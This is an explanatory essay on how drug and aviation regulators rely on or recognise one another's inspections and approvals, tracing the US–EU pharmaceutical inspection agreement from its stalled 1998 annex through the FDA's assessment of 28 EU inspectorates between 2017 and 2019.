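# Mutual recognition of drug factory inspections and aircraft approvals, and what it implies for AI licensing

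## What one regulator can take over from another

Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country accepts checks that another country's regulator has made. Governments have used it for decades in medicines and civil aviation, where companies sell across borders and mistakes can be fatal.

When a factory in Ireland makes tablets for American patients, Irish inspectors visit it because it is in Ireland. The US authorities have a duty to those patients to know that the factory is clean and competent, so they can either send their own inspectors or use what the Irish inspectors found. A *mutual recognition agreement* is a treaty-level agreement under which each side accepts specified inspections, findings or certificates from the other. *Reliance* is a looser arrangement in which a regulator uses another regulator's work as evidence but makes its own decision.

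### Approving the product and approving the organisation

A medicine can fail patients because the drug itself is useless or harmful, or because the factory makes it badly, for example by putting the wrong dose in the tablet. Regulators check for these two problems separately. Before authorising a new blood-pressure tablet for sale, a regulator reviews the company's data on its quality, safety and efficacy. Inspectors also visit the factory to check that it follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how companies must make, test and document medicines.

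Aircraft approvals are split in the same way. A *type certificate* approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, after engineers have satisfied the regulator that, for example, the wing will carry its loads. A mechanic can still ruin that wing by drilling the bolt holes off-centre, so regulators also give *organisation approvals*, which permit a company to design, make or maintain products after the regulator has assessed its staff, procedures and quality system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets separate standards for each kind of approval in *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2018). The standards for repair stations cover the procedures manual, quality assurance system, facilities, personnel and records. Each aircraft also carries a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registers it.

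Approval of a product and approval of an organisation sometimes overlap. ICAO notes that the authorities in some countries make design approval easier by approving the design organisation first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes visits a factory because of a single product. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) distinguishes routine surveillance inspections, which check whether a manufacturer follows GMP in general, from pre-approval inspections, in which inspectors verify the data in one application and judge whether the plant can make that drug consistently.

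The distinction matters for recognition because organisations change faster than designs do. A drug formula or wing design stays the same until someone applies to change it, whereas a factory can lose its best people in a year. The FDA calls an inspection "a snapshot in time". A regulator that accepts a foreign regulator's inspection of a factory is therefore also relying on that regulator to inspect it again.

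### Who the regulators are

In the United States, the FDA both approves medicines and inspects the factories that make them. The European Union divides the work. The European Medicines Agency evaluates many new medicines for the whole EU and coordinates inspections, but the inspectors work for national authorities. EU law sets common requirements but leaves each of the 27 member states some discretion in applying them, so the FDA assessed each national authority separately under its drug inspection agreement with the EU.

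The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs, while national aviation authorities keep the aircraft registers and supervise many of the airlines and repair stations. The European Commission leads for Europe on the board that oversees the aviation agreement with the United States, with EASA assisting and the national authorities attending (Council of the European Union, 2011). The agreement does not apply to Norway, Iceland, Switzerland or Liechtenstein, although all four belong to EASA (EASA, *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, 2026).

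In aviation, the *certificating authority* is the regulator that first approves a design, normally the one in the designer's home country. The *validating authority* approves the same design for its own territory, relying on part of the first regulator's work.

### Findings and decisions

The standard vocabulary for medicines comes from the World Health Organization. WHO (2021) defines reliance as the act by which one authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to" another's assessments in reaching its own decision, for which it remains responsible and accountable. Recognition is a more formal kind of reliance, in which an authority accepts "the regulatory decision of another regulator or trusted institution" with no further assessment. It usually needs binding legal provisions, and it should rest on evidence that the other authority's requirements are sufficient to meet the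 relying authority's own. A country can recognise another's decisions without having its own recognised in return. For mutual recognition, the two sides normally have to show first that their systems are equivalent, which WHO warns takes considerable time and resources.

These definitions depend on the difference between a finding and a decision. A *finding* is a regulator's recorded conclusion about facts or compliance. Suppose Irish inspectors conclude that a factory does not clean its mixing vessels between products. Choosing how to respond is a decision, which can differ between countries. A European authority may issue a statement of non-compliance, after which the factory's products can no longer be marketed in the EU. The FDA may send a Warning Letter, which it describes as an advisory notice, not an enforcement action. Under the US–EU agreement, each side relies on the facts from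 an inspection and chooses its own response.

US aviation law reserves even more of the decision for the domestic regulator. In a circular on imported aircraft, the FAA (1982) explained that a US certificate for a foreign product is a finding by the FAA Administrator that the product meets US standards or is equally safe. The Administrator makes this legal finding even if European engineers did nearly all the testing.

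### Four degrees of trust

How much the second regulator still has to do depends on how much it trusts the first. Two examples are the Irish tablet factory from earlier and a French-designed business jet that an American buyer wants to register in the US.

At the lowest level, regulators only exchange information. For example, the Irish inspectorate sends the FDA its report. FDA staff may use it to schedule a visit sooner or plan a closer look at one production line, but they still inspect the factory themselves. Even this exchange needs legal arrangements, because inspection reports contain trade secrets. In 2012, Congress first allowed the FDA to share some of these secrets with foreign governments without the company's written consent.

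The FAA places more trust in EASA when it certifies the jet. With the same degree of trust, it would receive EASA's test reports and its engineers would work through the whole design themselves. Instead, under its *Issue of type certificate* rule, the FAA may certify an imported product if the United States has an agreement with the exporting country and the designer's home state certifies that the product meets the applicable requirements. Under the FAA's instructions to its staff, *Type Validation and Post-type Validation Procedures* (2017), the agency accepts no application without an agreement.

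The next degree is relying on the other regulator's findings. The FDA accepts the Irish report instead of making its own routine visit. Its experts still read the report, can question the Irish inspectors, and decide for themselves whether the factory needs further attention. The FDA also keeps the right to inspect at any time. With the jet, EASA's engineers might check the brakes against a US requirement on the FAA's behalf. The FAA would accept their conclusion but still examine other parts of the design itself.

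With *validation*, the second regulator assumes the first approval is sound, reviews a limited set of points, and issues its own certificate. The FAA tells its staff that validation "is not a recertification." For the French jet, FAA engineers would draw up a work plan and focus on the riskiest areas, such as those where American and European standards differ significantly. The closest equivalent for the factory is when a company asks the FDA to approve a new tablet that the Irish plant will make. The FDA can use the Irish surveillance reports to judge whether it needs a pre-approval inspection. If it does inspect, its inspectors go to answer questions about that tablet. The FDA then approves or refuses the drug.

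At the highest degree of recognition, the second regulator accepts the first one's certificate without review. EASA describes two versions of this between itself and the FAA. In "streamlined validation", the second authority issues its own approval without any technical involvement. In outright acceptance, it issues nothing, because the first authority's approval already counts in its system. The difference matters because a regulator that has issued its own type certificate can suspend it. Under ICAO standards, a state that does so must immediately notify the state where the designer is based. The US–EU drug agreement does not go as far as acceptance without review, in which the FDA would file an Irish GMP certificate and never ask for the inspection report.

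Even then, the relying regulator has some work to do. It has to know that the product in front of it is the one the other regulator assessed. WHO wants authorities to verify this "sameness" under every form of reliance by checking that the composition, strength, manufacturing process and suppliers of the active ingredient are the same. WHO's scale for drug approvals starts with that check and adds work from there. A regulator may also ask whether the foreign conclusion fits local conditions, such as a hotter climate in which the tablets must stay stable. It may run a shortened assessment of the data using the foreign report, or assess the drug jointly with other authorities. For aircraft, the remaining work lasts as long as the fleet flies. The FAA says a validating authority needs confidence in the other side's ability to support aircraft already in service, as well as in its original findings.

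Regulators tend to move up this scale slowly. WHO suggests that they start by exchanging assessment reports, then move on to shared work, and try lower-risk products first. The FAA may do less technical review of a foreign design as its confidence in the foreign authority grows.

### The Chicago Convention

Aviation has one rule of full acceptance that binds almost every state. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, certificates of airworthiness and crew licences from the state that registers an aircraft "shall be recognized as valid by the other contracting States". Other states must do this only if the requirements behind the certificate or licence equal or exceed the minimum standards that states set under the Convention. For aircraft, ICAO has declared its airworthiness standards to be that minimum.

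The rule in Article 33 is narrower than its wording suggests, because ICAO ties it to the flight of foreign aircraft "into or over" a state's territory. A jet on the French register can land in New York on its French certificate without the FAA reviewing its design. If an American buys that jet and moves it to the US register, the United States becomes responsible for the certificate and Article 33 no longer applies. A state that issues a type certificate for another state's design must have "satisfactory evidence" that the design complies, which ICAO defines as whatever documents or activities the issuing state accepts as sufficient. An imported aircraft can therefore face a long review even if it could already fly into the country without one. Article 33 also does not mention type certificates or organisation approvals, so states that want to recognise those have had to make separate agreements.

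ICAO once hoped for more uniformity. When it adopted its first airworthiness standards in 1949, it expected aircraft to be certified in common international categories, but states could not agree on performance standards. In 1956 the ICAO Council dropped the categories and settled for broad standards, leaving each state to write or borrow its own detailed code. An attempt to supplement the broad standards with more detailed specifications also stalled, and in 1970 the responsible committee recommended abandoning it. The recognition rule needed minimum standards that every state accepted, but it has worked without a common detailed code.

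South Africa complained to ICAO's assembly, in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* (2022), that states still make holders of foreign approvals obtain a similar local one, even where the two systems are equivalent. It added that existing agreements usually favour developed states. The paper gives no cases or figures, and part of the complaint seems to concern approvals that Article 33 never covered. But it does identify a real gap, because a country can score well in ICAO's safety audits and other states still have no obligation to rely on its regulator's work beyond what Article 33 covers. For medicines, no comparable worldwide treaty obliges a state to accept another's factory inspections.

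### Why states want this, and what they risk

The most obvious reason for regulators to rely on each other's inspections is to avoid duplicating work. Before their agreement took effect, the FDA and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even when it had a strong record. Inspectors are scarce, so visiting a good factory in Ireland leaves less time for inspecting doubtful ones elsewhere. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum gives a similar reason for reliance in its own field, describing regulators, companies and certifying bodies as increasingly short of resources while products grow more complex (IMDRF, 2026).

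Trade is also a reason for mutual recognition, though regulators are reluctant to say so. The FAA (1982) insisted that its bilateral airworthiness agreements were technical, not trade, agreements, but explained in the same passage that without them manufacturers would have to repeat tests and analysis for each importing country.

The size of the benefits is hard to establish. APACMed (2026), a report from the Asia-Pacific medical technology industry association, concedes that authorities sometimes measure reliance programmes by the number of agreements signed rather than by the time or staff saved.

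Relying on another regulator also risks repeating its mistakes. If Irish inspectors miss a contaminated production line, an FDA that relied on them misses it too, because it sent no inspectors of its own who might have caught it. An error can also pass through several regulators. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment, but accepts that an authority may sometimes rely on a decision that was itself based on another authority's. Three authorities may then approve a product that only one of them actually reviewed.

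Governments also fear that reliance will dilute national decision-making, according to APACMed, which answers that the frameworks expressly leave final responsibility with each regulator. In practice, though, a regulator can disagree with a foreign report only if it still employs people who can find fault with it, and an authority that stops doing a kind of work will gradually lose those people. Even WHO, which strongly favours reliance, insists that it does not remove the need for a capable local authority.

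Companies save money when a regulator drops a repeated review, and their associations lobby for wider reliance, as the drug makers' federation IFPMA does in *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization* (2025). They may well be right, but they would want fewer inspections even if they were wrong. The regulator whose work is relied on can also come under pressure, because its own government wants the companies it supervises to export. The FDA therefore reviews a European country's conflict-of-interest policies, along with its inspectors' training records and samples of their reports, before accepting its inspectorate's work.

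## The drug inspection agreement: failure in 1998, assessment from 2014 to 2019

The FDA's checks on each European inspectorate are part of a second attempt at mutual recognition. The first began in 1998, when the United States and the European Community (EC), which signed trade treaties for the EU's member states, agreed to start accepting each other's drug factory inspections after three years of preparation. That part of the agreement never came into operation. In 2017 the two sides tried again, with a narrower American test, a fixed set of documents and a deadline for the FDA to finish its assessments, after which the deal would lapse if they were incomplete. The FDA finished four days before the deadline.

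### Why the 1998 annex failed

The agreement took effect on 1 December 1998. It had a general framework and six annexes for different industries. The FDA regulated the products in two of the annexes, medicines and medical devices, according to its notice in the Federal Register (1998). Other US agencies were responsible for the other four, which covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether electronic devices interfere with one another), electrical safety and recreational boats.

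In the *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, the parties called the equivalence of their regulatory systems "the cornerstone" of the annex. During the transition, their inspectors would exchange reports, train together and visit factories together. A joint committee with one vote per side would then agree unanimously on a list of equivalent authorities. Importing authorities would "normally" endorse reports from any authority on that list. To qualify, an authority needed both a regulatory system that covered a long list of criteria and "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance". The parties had not settled on a definition of GMP, so the annex included an American paragraph and a European one, with a note that the merger was tentative and "to be revisited".

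Eight months into the transition, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the FDA's progress. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) reports that FDA staff planned to read each country's laws and procedures, visit to verify them, and then watch that country's inspectors at work, stopping wherever they found serious deficiencies. The FDA had described its own system on about 30 criteria as a benchmark, but had not decided how close a foreign system had to come on each one. Its assessment teams would decide this while assessing the first countries and record their reasoning for the later ones. The FDA also planned to withhold all final judgements until the end of the transition so as to treat all 15 member states alike, but this meant that no country could qualify early and give the two sides some practice.

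The work was also expensive. The FDA expected to spend about $10 million over four years and use the equivalent of about 35 full-time staff a year during the transition. The annex required both sides to finish only as fast as "the resources of the authorities allow".

Public Citizen (2000), an American consumer advocacy group, thought the criteria were too loose to protect consumers. In a letter to the FDA, it noted that one criterion was whether a regulator had the authority to inspect factories. Nearly every European regulator had that authority, so the group asked for figures showing whether they used it, including how many factories they inspected, how long they stayed and how many inspectors they sent. It also objected that officials would decide on equivalence in closed meetings and tell the public afterwards. The GAO wanted countries treated consistently and Public Citizen wanted them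 treated strictly, but both complaints arose because nobody had said what would be enough to meet the criteria.

The transition ended on 30 November 2001 without a formal extension. The European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004) reported little activity since. The Commission had asked the FDA several times for a programme to evaluate the member states, most recently in March 2003, and the FDA still seemed to be considering the request. The only working part was a system for the two sides to alert each other to defective products.

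Explanations for the failure differ. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, blame a lack of basic trust. The FDA felt it had to review the EU's directives and then every member state's own laws, structures and practices. In their view, recognition starts from the idea that other governments also care about their patients' safety, and that idea was missing. They also cite press reports from 2002 that American experts suspected the Commission of being half-hearted, because a close comparison might have shown that member states applied GMP inconsistently. The trade magazine PharmTech points to disputes over commercial secrets and to the FDA's doubts about the competence of all the national authorities, which became critical after ten more countries joined the EU in 2004. But enlargement came more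 than two years after the transition had ended, so it can only explain why nobody revived the annex.

The GAO's account deserves the most weight, because its auditors identified the missing method while there was still time to supply one. The EU's other agreements are also evidence against the idea that European inspectorates were simply too weak. By October 2004, according to the European Commission, the EU had working drug inspection agreements with Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. Preparations with Canada had taken more than four years, but they had ended in recognition. However, these partners were asking for less than the FDA. Most exchanged certificates of GMP compliance and requested a full inspection report only when they had a reason, whereas the US annex provided for the reports themselves. Because the FDA intended to read the reports, it had more reason to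 worry about who wrote them.

### The other five annexes

The annexes on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility came into operation in December 2000. Under them, each side recognised the other's testing laboratories, which checked products against the importing country's rules. International standards already covered much of the telecommunications industry, and the EU was moving towards letting manufacturers declare their own compliance, which reduced the need for recognition. The annex on recreational boats worked from 2000 until 2006, when it fell out of use after the EU added emissions and noise rules outside its scope. The annex on medical devices got two extra years of transition and was defunct by 2003.

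The electrical safety annex led to an open dispute. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was supposed to rely on European authorities to inspect European laboratories. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, OSHA received applications that the authorities had passed on without much review, largely in languages other than English, and it insisted on making its own visits. The Council of the European Union responded by suspending all of the EU's obligations under the annex, saying the United States had failed to meet its own (*Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations*, 2003).

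Pelkmans and de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, estimate that the agreement succeeded for only about a fifth of the export flows at the time. They add that EU negotiators had included three industries where European exporters were strong, to balance the deal, and that the problems were concentrated in those three. A trade negotiator can exchange access to one market for access to another, but the regulator who has to carry out the deal is worried about contaminated tablets or electric shocks, and will not become less careful because the overall package is fair. The Commission similarly concluded in 2004 that political agreements could not guarantee results if an independent agency had to carry them out.

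### A different test in 2017

The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) still contained the old annex's provisions, including its cornerstone, the determination that the two sides' regulatory systems were equivalent. By then Congress had allowed the FDA to share trade secrets with foreign inspectorates, and the EU had found an easier way to show the FDA how its inspectorates worked. In September 2014 it invited the FDA to observe the audits that European authorities already carried out on one another.

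For a time, a new drug agreement looked as if it would be part of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a much larger trade deal then under negotiation. PharmTech reports that when those talks stalled, the drug agreement went ahead separately. The US Trade Representative signed it on 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, and the EU's trade commissioner signed it on 1 March.

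The new annex, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017), gives each side its own test. The EU assesses whether the FDA is *equivalent*, meaning that its regulatory system is "sufficiently comparable" for its inspections and the resulting documents to "provide adequate information to determine" whether a factory has met the legal requirements. This is nearly the same definition as in 1998. The FDA assesses whether each European authority is *capable*. A capable authority is one that the FDA "has determined is capable according to the criteria" in an appendix. This definition is circular, so its content comes entirely from the criteria. The parties clarified that a capable authority need not have procedures "identical to FDA's procedures".

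Both sides apply the same seven criteria. The authority must:

1. have legal power to inspect factories against a GMP standard;
2. manage conflicts of interest ethically;
3. be able to evaluate risks and reduce them;
4. maintain appropriate oversight of the factories in its jurisdiction;
5. have sufficient resources and use them;
6. employ trained and qualified inspectors who can identify practices that may harm patients;
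7. have the tools to protect the public from poor-quality medicines.

Public Citizen would hardly have found these criteria more exact than the 30 it criticised in 2000. Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" still leave the assessor a lot of room, and there is no minimum number of inspections. The fifth criterion at least covers whether an authority uses its resources as well as whether it has them. The procedure improved more. The parties fixed in advance what evidence the FDA would see and how long it could take to judge it. They also dropped the unanimous vote on a joint list, and each side now decides for itself which authorities to recognise and notifies the other.

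An authority that fails is entitled to reasons detailed enough to show it what to correct. Once it has made the corrections, the FDA can reassess only those points. In the meantime, if the FDA needs a routine inspection in that country, the authority can ask a recognised EU inspectorate to do it. Before the FDA recognised Slovakia, for example, Austrian inspectors could have visited a Slovak factory in place of Slovak inspectors.

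### What each inspectorate had to submit

The FDA would not start an assessment until it had a complete package from the authority. The main item was the report of a recent audit under the EU's Joint Audit Programme, described below. The FDA needed three months' notice of that audit so that it could send an observer. During the audit, the auditors accompanied the authority's inspectors on a factory inspection. The package also included the auditors' account of that inspection, any corrective measures, and the documents supporting the auditors' conclusions on the points that the FDA considered essential and on every point that the authority had to correct.

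The rest of the package consisted of:

- an FDA questionnaire on conflicts of interest, signed by a senior official of the authority;
- four of the authority's inspection reports, including the one from the observed inspection;
- its procedures for finalising inspection reports, or a description of them;
- its procedures for training and qualifying inspectors, with the training files of everyone who had carried out the four inspections;
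- its latest inventory of the factories under its jurisdiction.

These items let the FDA check one document against another. If an Irish inspector wrote a report on a factory that makes sterile injections, FDA staff could look in that inspector's training file for a course on sterile manufacturing. They could compare the inventory with the authority's staffing to judge whether it had enough inspectors to cover the plants. They could also ask for more information, or waive an item and accept a substitute.

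Preparing a package took about two months. The EU had to send the FDA the final audit report at least 60 days before the deadline. The FDA then had 20 days to return a checklist of the documents it wanted, and the authority had 40 days to assemble them. The documents were then translated into English. After receiving the translations, the FDA had no more than 70 calendar days to reach a decision, with two teams each working on one authority.

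Once the FDA recognizes an authority, it can also use the authority's reports of inspections made before recognition, back to a "reference date." The FDA calculates this date by taking into account the authority's latest audit, its conflict-of-interest rules and when it completed its corrective actions.

### The Joint Audit Programme

The assessment was feasible because Europe had already built a system for auditing inspectorates. In October 2000, while the first annex was stalled, the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies decided to have their inspectorates audit one another, partly to satisfy countries with which the EU had recognition agreements. The audits began in 2002. They now cover 44 inspectorates for human and veterinary medicines in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), the network that runs the programme.

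An audit starts with the inspectorate rating itself against a checklist. A team of trained auditors, mostly inspectors from other national authorities, then reviews its documents and visits. The EMA's *Joint Audit Programme for EEA GMP inspectorates* (2020) sets out what they look at, from the licensing of manufacturers and the training of inspectors to the handling of complaints and urgent alerts. The auditors reach a conclusion on every indicator in the checklist and agree a plan to correct any failings. A committee of national officials follows up the plan. It can refer serious unresolved problems to a wider group of inspectors, which can take them to the agency heads.

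The checklist has 78 indicators. The EU took them from the programme that the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) uses to assess its members, and added a supplement on EU requirements. PIC/S is a non-binding arrangement among 56 medicines authorities worldwide that tries to harmonise how they inspect factories. The FDA is also a member, so when its observers watched an audit in Lisbon or Riga, the auditors were largely using criteria that the FDA had already accepted. Since August 2016, the EU and PIC/S have also accepted the results of each other's audits, so that an inspectorate need not be audited twice.

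The programme supplied much of what the FDA had lacked in 1999. It broke vague criteria into points that an auditor could mark as fulfilled or not, and others paid for most of the work. FDA staff still had to travel. Abdoo, the FDA's associate commissioner for global policy, writes in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019) that the agency sent experts to observe audits of all 28 inspectorates, starting in 2014. After each audit, the FDA made its own assessment from the package.

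### One agency against twenty-eight

The EU had to assess only one agency, the FDA, and finished in the summer of 2017. Its auditors examined the FDA along the lines of the Joint Audit Programme, and its lawyers compared American GMP requirements with European ones. The FDA had to repeat its assessment 28 times, once for each member state, because the United Kingdom was still a member.

The figure of 28 understates the number of inspecting authorities. In Germany the federal states inspect drug factories, and the 1998 annex listed the authorities of all 16 separately. The 2017 annex treats a central coordinating office as covering all of them, and likewise places Spain's regional authorities under the national agency. This kept the task manageable, but it meant that the FDA would recognise inspectors in both Bavaria and Bremen based on one German package.

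The imbalance also affected bargaining power. The FDA could recognise France and leave Bulgaria waiting, whereas the EU could only accept or reject the FDA as a whole. European governments did not want an agreement that sorted them into trusted and untrusted members, and the deadlines protected them against that.

### The deadlines

Recognition was due to start on 1 November 2017, but only if the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities by then. If the FDA had their complete packages but was late assessing them, recognition would start once it had assessed eight. The annex would end on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had received every package on time but had not completed all 28 assessments. Each late package would postpone that end date by 90 days.

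American exporters had their own reason to want the FDA to finish its assessments. Companies that import medicines into the EU normally have to test each batch again on arrival. The EU promised to lift this requirement for medicines made and tested in the United States, but only once the FDA had recognised every member state. US companies therefore stood to gain if the FDA recognised the Slovak inspectorate, even if they had no interest in Slovakia itself.

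The schedule was tight. The FDA had two teams to assess 28 authorities, so it needed 14 rounds, which would take 980 days at the maximum of 70 days each. The first packages were due on 1 January 2017, before either side had signed the annex, which left 925 days until the deadline of 15 July 2019. To finish on time, the FDA had to average no more than 66 days per round, even with no time for translation or gaps between rounds.

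The schedule was even tighter at the end, because the last seven packages were not due until 15 June 2018. By that date the FDA had recognised 14 authorities and had 14 left to recognise. Seven more rounds at full length would take 490 days, and it had 395, although its teams may already have started on some of the 14. One late package would have given the FDA 90 more days, but it did not need the extra time.

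| Deadline in the annex | Assessments due | Countries whose authorities the FDA recognised in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 1 March 2018 | 4 more | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania |
| 1 June 2018 | 2 more | Ireland, Lithuania |
| 1 December 2018 | 6 more | Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Latvia, Estonia |
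| 15 July 2019 | 8 more | Poland, Slovenia, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Germany, Slovakia |

The dates come from the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), except for the United Kingdom, which the EMA no longer lists. An archived FDA page, *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*, gives 1 November 2017 for the British regulator, so it was one of the eight needed for the agreement to start. The FDA met every instalment exactly. It recognised Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July 2019, and the EU lifted the batch-testing requirement the same day.

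The FDA had made very little progress by 2004, but this time it kept to a timetable for two and a half years. This was probably due in large part to the deadlines, along with evidence that was easier to gather. But the deadlines also raise the question of whether the FDA was free to fail anyone. A negative result would not by itself have ended the annex, because it still counted as a completed assessment. Rejection was risky, though, because if the two sides could not settle a disagreement about an assessment, the EU could declare a formal dispute and the annex would end three months later.

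All 28 authorities passed. The process may have worked as intended, since each authority had been audited and had a chance to correct its faults before the FDA judged it. Or the FDA may have given the last few the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because the EU does not share audit results beyond the participating European countries unless the inspectorate's own government asks it to, and the parties publish a list of recognised authorities without the reasoning behind it. Lutter and Zorn, who studied the FDA's cooperation with the EU from public sources, found plenty of information about its agreements but "no meaningful information" about its progress in carrying them out.

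### What an observer can learn from an audit

Suppose an FDA official observes the audit of the Irish inspectorate. She spends a few days in a Dublin office watching auditors from, say, Austria and Portugal go through files and question the staff, then joins them as they follow an Irish inspector around a tablet factory. If the inspector overlooks a badly cleaned mixing vessel, she has evidence about the quality of Irish inspections. If the auditors miss it too, she also has evidence about the Joint Audit Programme, which the FDA will have to rely on for years afterwards. She would learn less about either from reading documents. She can also see whether the auditors are willing to embarrass a fellow regulator.

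The observer's role is limited, though. Under the rules that the EMA published in July 2020, observers may question the auditors at times agreed beforehand, but may not question the inspectorate during the audit. They may not ask for copies of the documents under review, and they receive the final report only if the inspectorate agrees. An inspectorate seeking US recognition had little choice but to agree, since the report had to go into its package. A treaty partner can ask for a bigger role and send a co-auditor, who helps carry out the audit but may not lead it. Before raising a problem, the co-auditor must discuss it with the lead auditor to confirm that EU rules were properly considered. If they disagree, the disagreement goes into the report.

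This last rule shows that the audit tests whether Ireland follows European law and procedure. The FDA wants to know whether Irish inspectors would catch the same faults as its own inspectors, and an inspectorate could follow every European procedure and still miss them. A more direct test would be to send American and Irish teams to the same factories separately and compare their findings. Even that would not be conclusive, since each inspection shows only a factory's condition at the time. The joint inspections planned in 1998 would have come closer to such a test, but their cost contributed to the failure of the first annex.

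The inspectorate also knows when the auditors are coming, so it can send its best inspector to the factory and tidy its files. Under the annex, the authority itself submits the four inspection reports in the package, a small sample that need not be random. Training files and procedures are harder to improve at short notice because they build up over years. But auditors cannot learn from a scheduled visit how an inspectorate behaves on an ordinary day, or whether it would shut down a major local employer.

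The auditors know inspection work from experience and can spot a weak inspection quickly. But inspectors from the authority they are judging may one day audit theirs, which gives them a reason to be lenient. That risk exists in any system of peer review, and having an American observer present is a useful check on it.

At the FDA's request, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine studied recognition and reliance agreements between medicines regulators around the world. Abdoo reports that the Academies found a surprising lack of data on how well these agreements worked, and that the FDA agreed it needed more. The 78 indicators are a reasonable guess, by people who have run inspectorates, at what makes one good. But until someone collects data on results, nobody can say whether a high score is associated with fewer bad medicines.

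### Keeping recognition

Inspectorates change, so the FDA does not treat its assessment as permanent. Each side has to monitor its own recognised authorities. The FDA requires each recognised European authority to be audited every five or six years, and it may observe the audit. If an authority goes six years without an audit, the FDA may audit it directly. The FDA can also suspend an authority.

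Under these conditions, recognition depends on an audit programme that European agencies have sometimes struggled to staff. Auditing 44 inspectorates every five years takes eight or nine audits a year. HMA reports three in 2022 and eleven in 2023, with fifteen planned for 2024 and nine for 2025. If all the planned audits took place, the four-year average was high enough, but a couple more years like 2022 would have brought some authorities close to the six-year limit.

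Auditors are scarce because each one is an inspector whom a national agency could otherwise send to factories. By October 2024, only 25 of the 42 authorities counted by the Austrian Agency for Health and Food Safety (AGES) were supplying any. AGES coordinates a project of more than €3 million, mostly funded by the EU, that trains auditors and helps pay for their travel and salaries. The Commission has also proposed writing the programme into EU pharmaceutical law and requiring every member state to provide trained auditors. A country that sends none still benefits from American recognition, which helps explain why volunteering has not been enough.

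### Veterinary medicines

The working scope of the 2017 annex did not include medicines for animals. The two sides promised only to consider adding them by July 2019. They did not decide to add them until 2023, after the EU had completed a separate assessment of the FDA's work on animal drugs in July 2022.

The FDA assessed veterinary medicines by the same process as human medicines, but often dealt with different authorities, because in many countries a ministry of agriculture or a food safety agency supervises the factories that make them. On 30 May 2023 the FDA recognised 16 member states. In 11 of these, according to the list of authorities in the 2017 annex, the same agency was responsible for both human and veterinary medicines, so the FDA already knew it. Nine more countries followed between June 2023 and September 2025. The EMA records that the FDA completed the assessments on 29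 May 2026, and the EU then stopped requiring importers to retest American veterinary medicines too.

The veterinary assessments took almost exactly three years from the first recognitions to the last, even though more than half of the countries qualified on the first day. The assessments for human medicines took 20 months. The 2017 annex had set no closing date for the veterinary assessments.

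## The drug inspection agreement in use

Once the FDA has recognised a European inspectorate, the 2017 annex sets how quickly the two must exchange reports, when either can refuse the other's report, and when either can send its own inspectors.

### From an Irish inspection to an American decision

The FDA cannot inspect every drug factory, so each year it ranks them by risk to decide which to visit. In fiscal 2019 it carried out about 1,700 inspections from a catalogue of about 4,200 factories, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). Suppose the Irish tablet factory is high on the list. The FDA asks the Irish authority for its latest inspection report instead of sending a team. The annex, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives the authority 30 calendar days to send it.

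The FDA must normally accept the report, but under Article 8(5) this only means relying on its factual findings, such as an uncleaned mixing vessel. FDA staff then put the inspection in one of three classes:

- **No action indicated:** the inspectors found no deficiencies, or only insignificant ones.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** they found deficiencies, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them.
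- **Official action indicated:** the deficiencies are serious enough for the FDA to act.

In the third case, the FDA might put the factory on import alert, which lets its staff detain the factory's products at the border. The Irish authority might decide that the company needs only a few months to improve its cleaning. If the two regulators disagree about a factory, the FDA expects them to discuss why.

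A bad classification can also hold up new drugs. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) examines nearly 10,000 recent applications that needed a factory assessment. The agency had held back 12% of them because of concerns about a factory, and in more than half of those cases the factory already had an official-action classification or was facing one. The FDA also uses its partners' inspections in these assessments, so an Irish inspector's findings could delay the American approval of a drug that the factory was not yet making when the inspector visited.

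The FDA publishes its classifications of its own and its partners' inspections together, so outsiders cannot tell whether it judges factories more leniently when it relies on a partner's report than when it inspects them itself.

### Refusing a report or asking for another inspection

The FDA can refuse a report in specific circumstances. The parties' examples include serious inconsistencies in the report and defects in products already on the market. The FDA must then give its reasons to the EU and the inspectorate, and it may ask for clarification. The inspectorate should normally reply with input from someone who took part in the inspection.

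If the FDA reads the report and decides the factory needs another inspection, it first asks the Irish authority to carry one out. The request must include the reason, the precise issues to examine and a timetable. The Irish authority has 15 calendar days to acknowledge the request and say whether it can keep to the timetable. It may also point out that a suitable report already exists. If it declines to inspect, the FDA can inspect the factory itself, and Irish inspectors can join.

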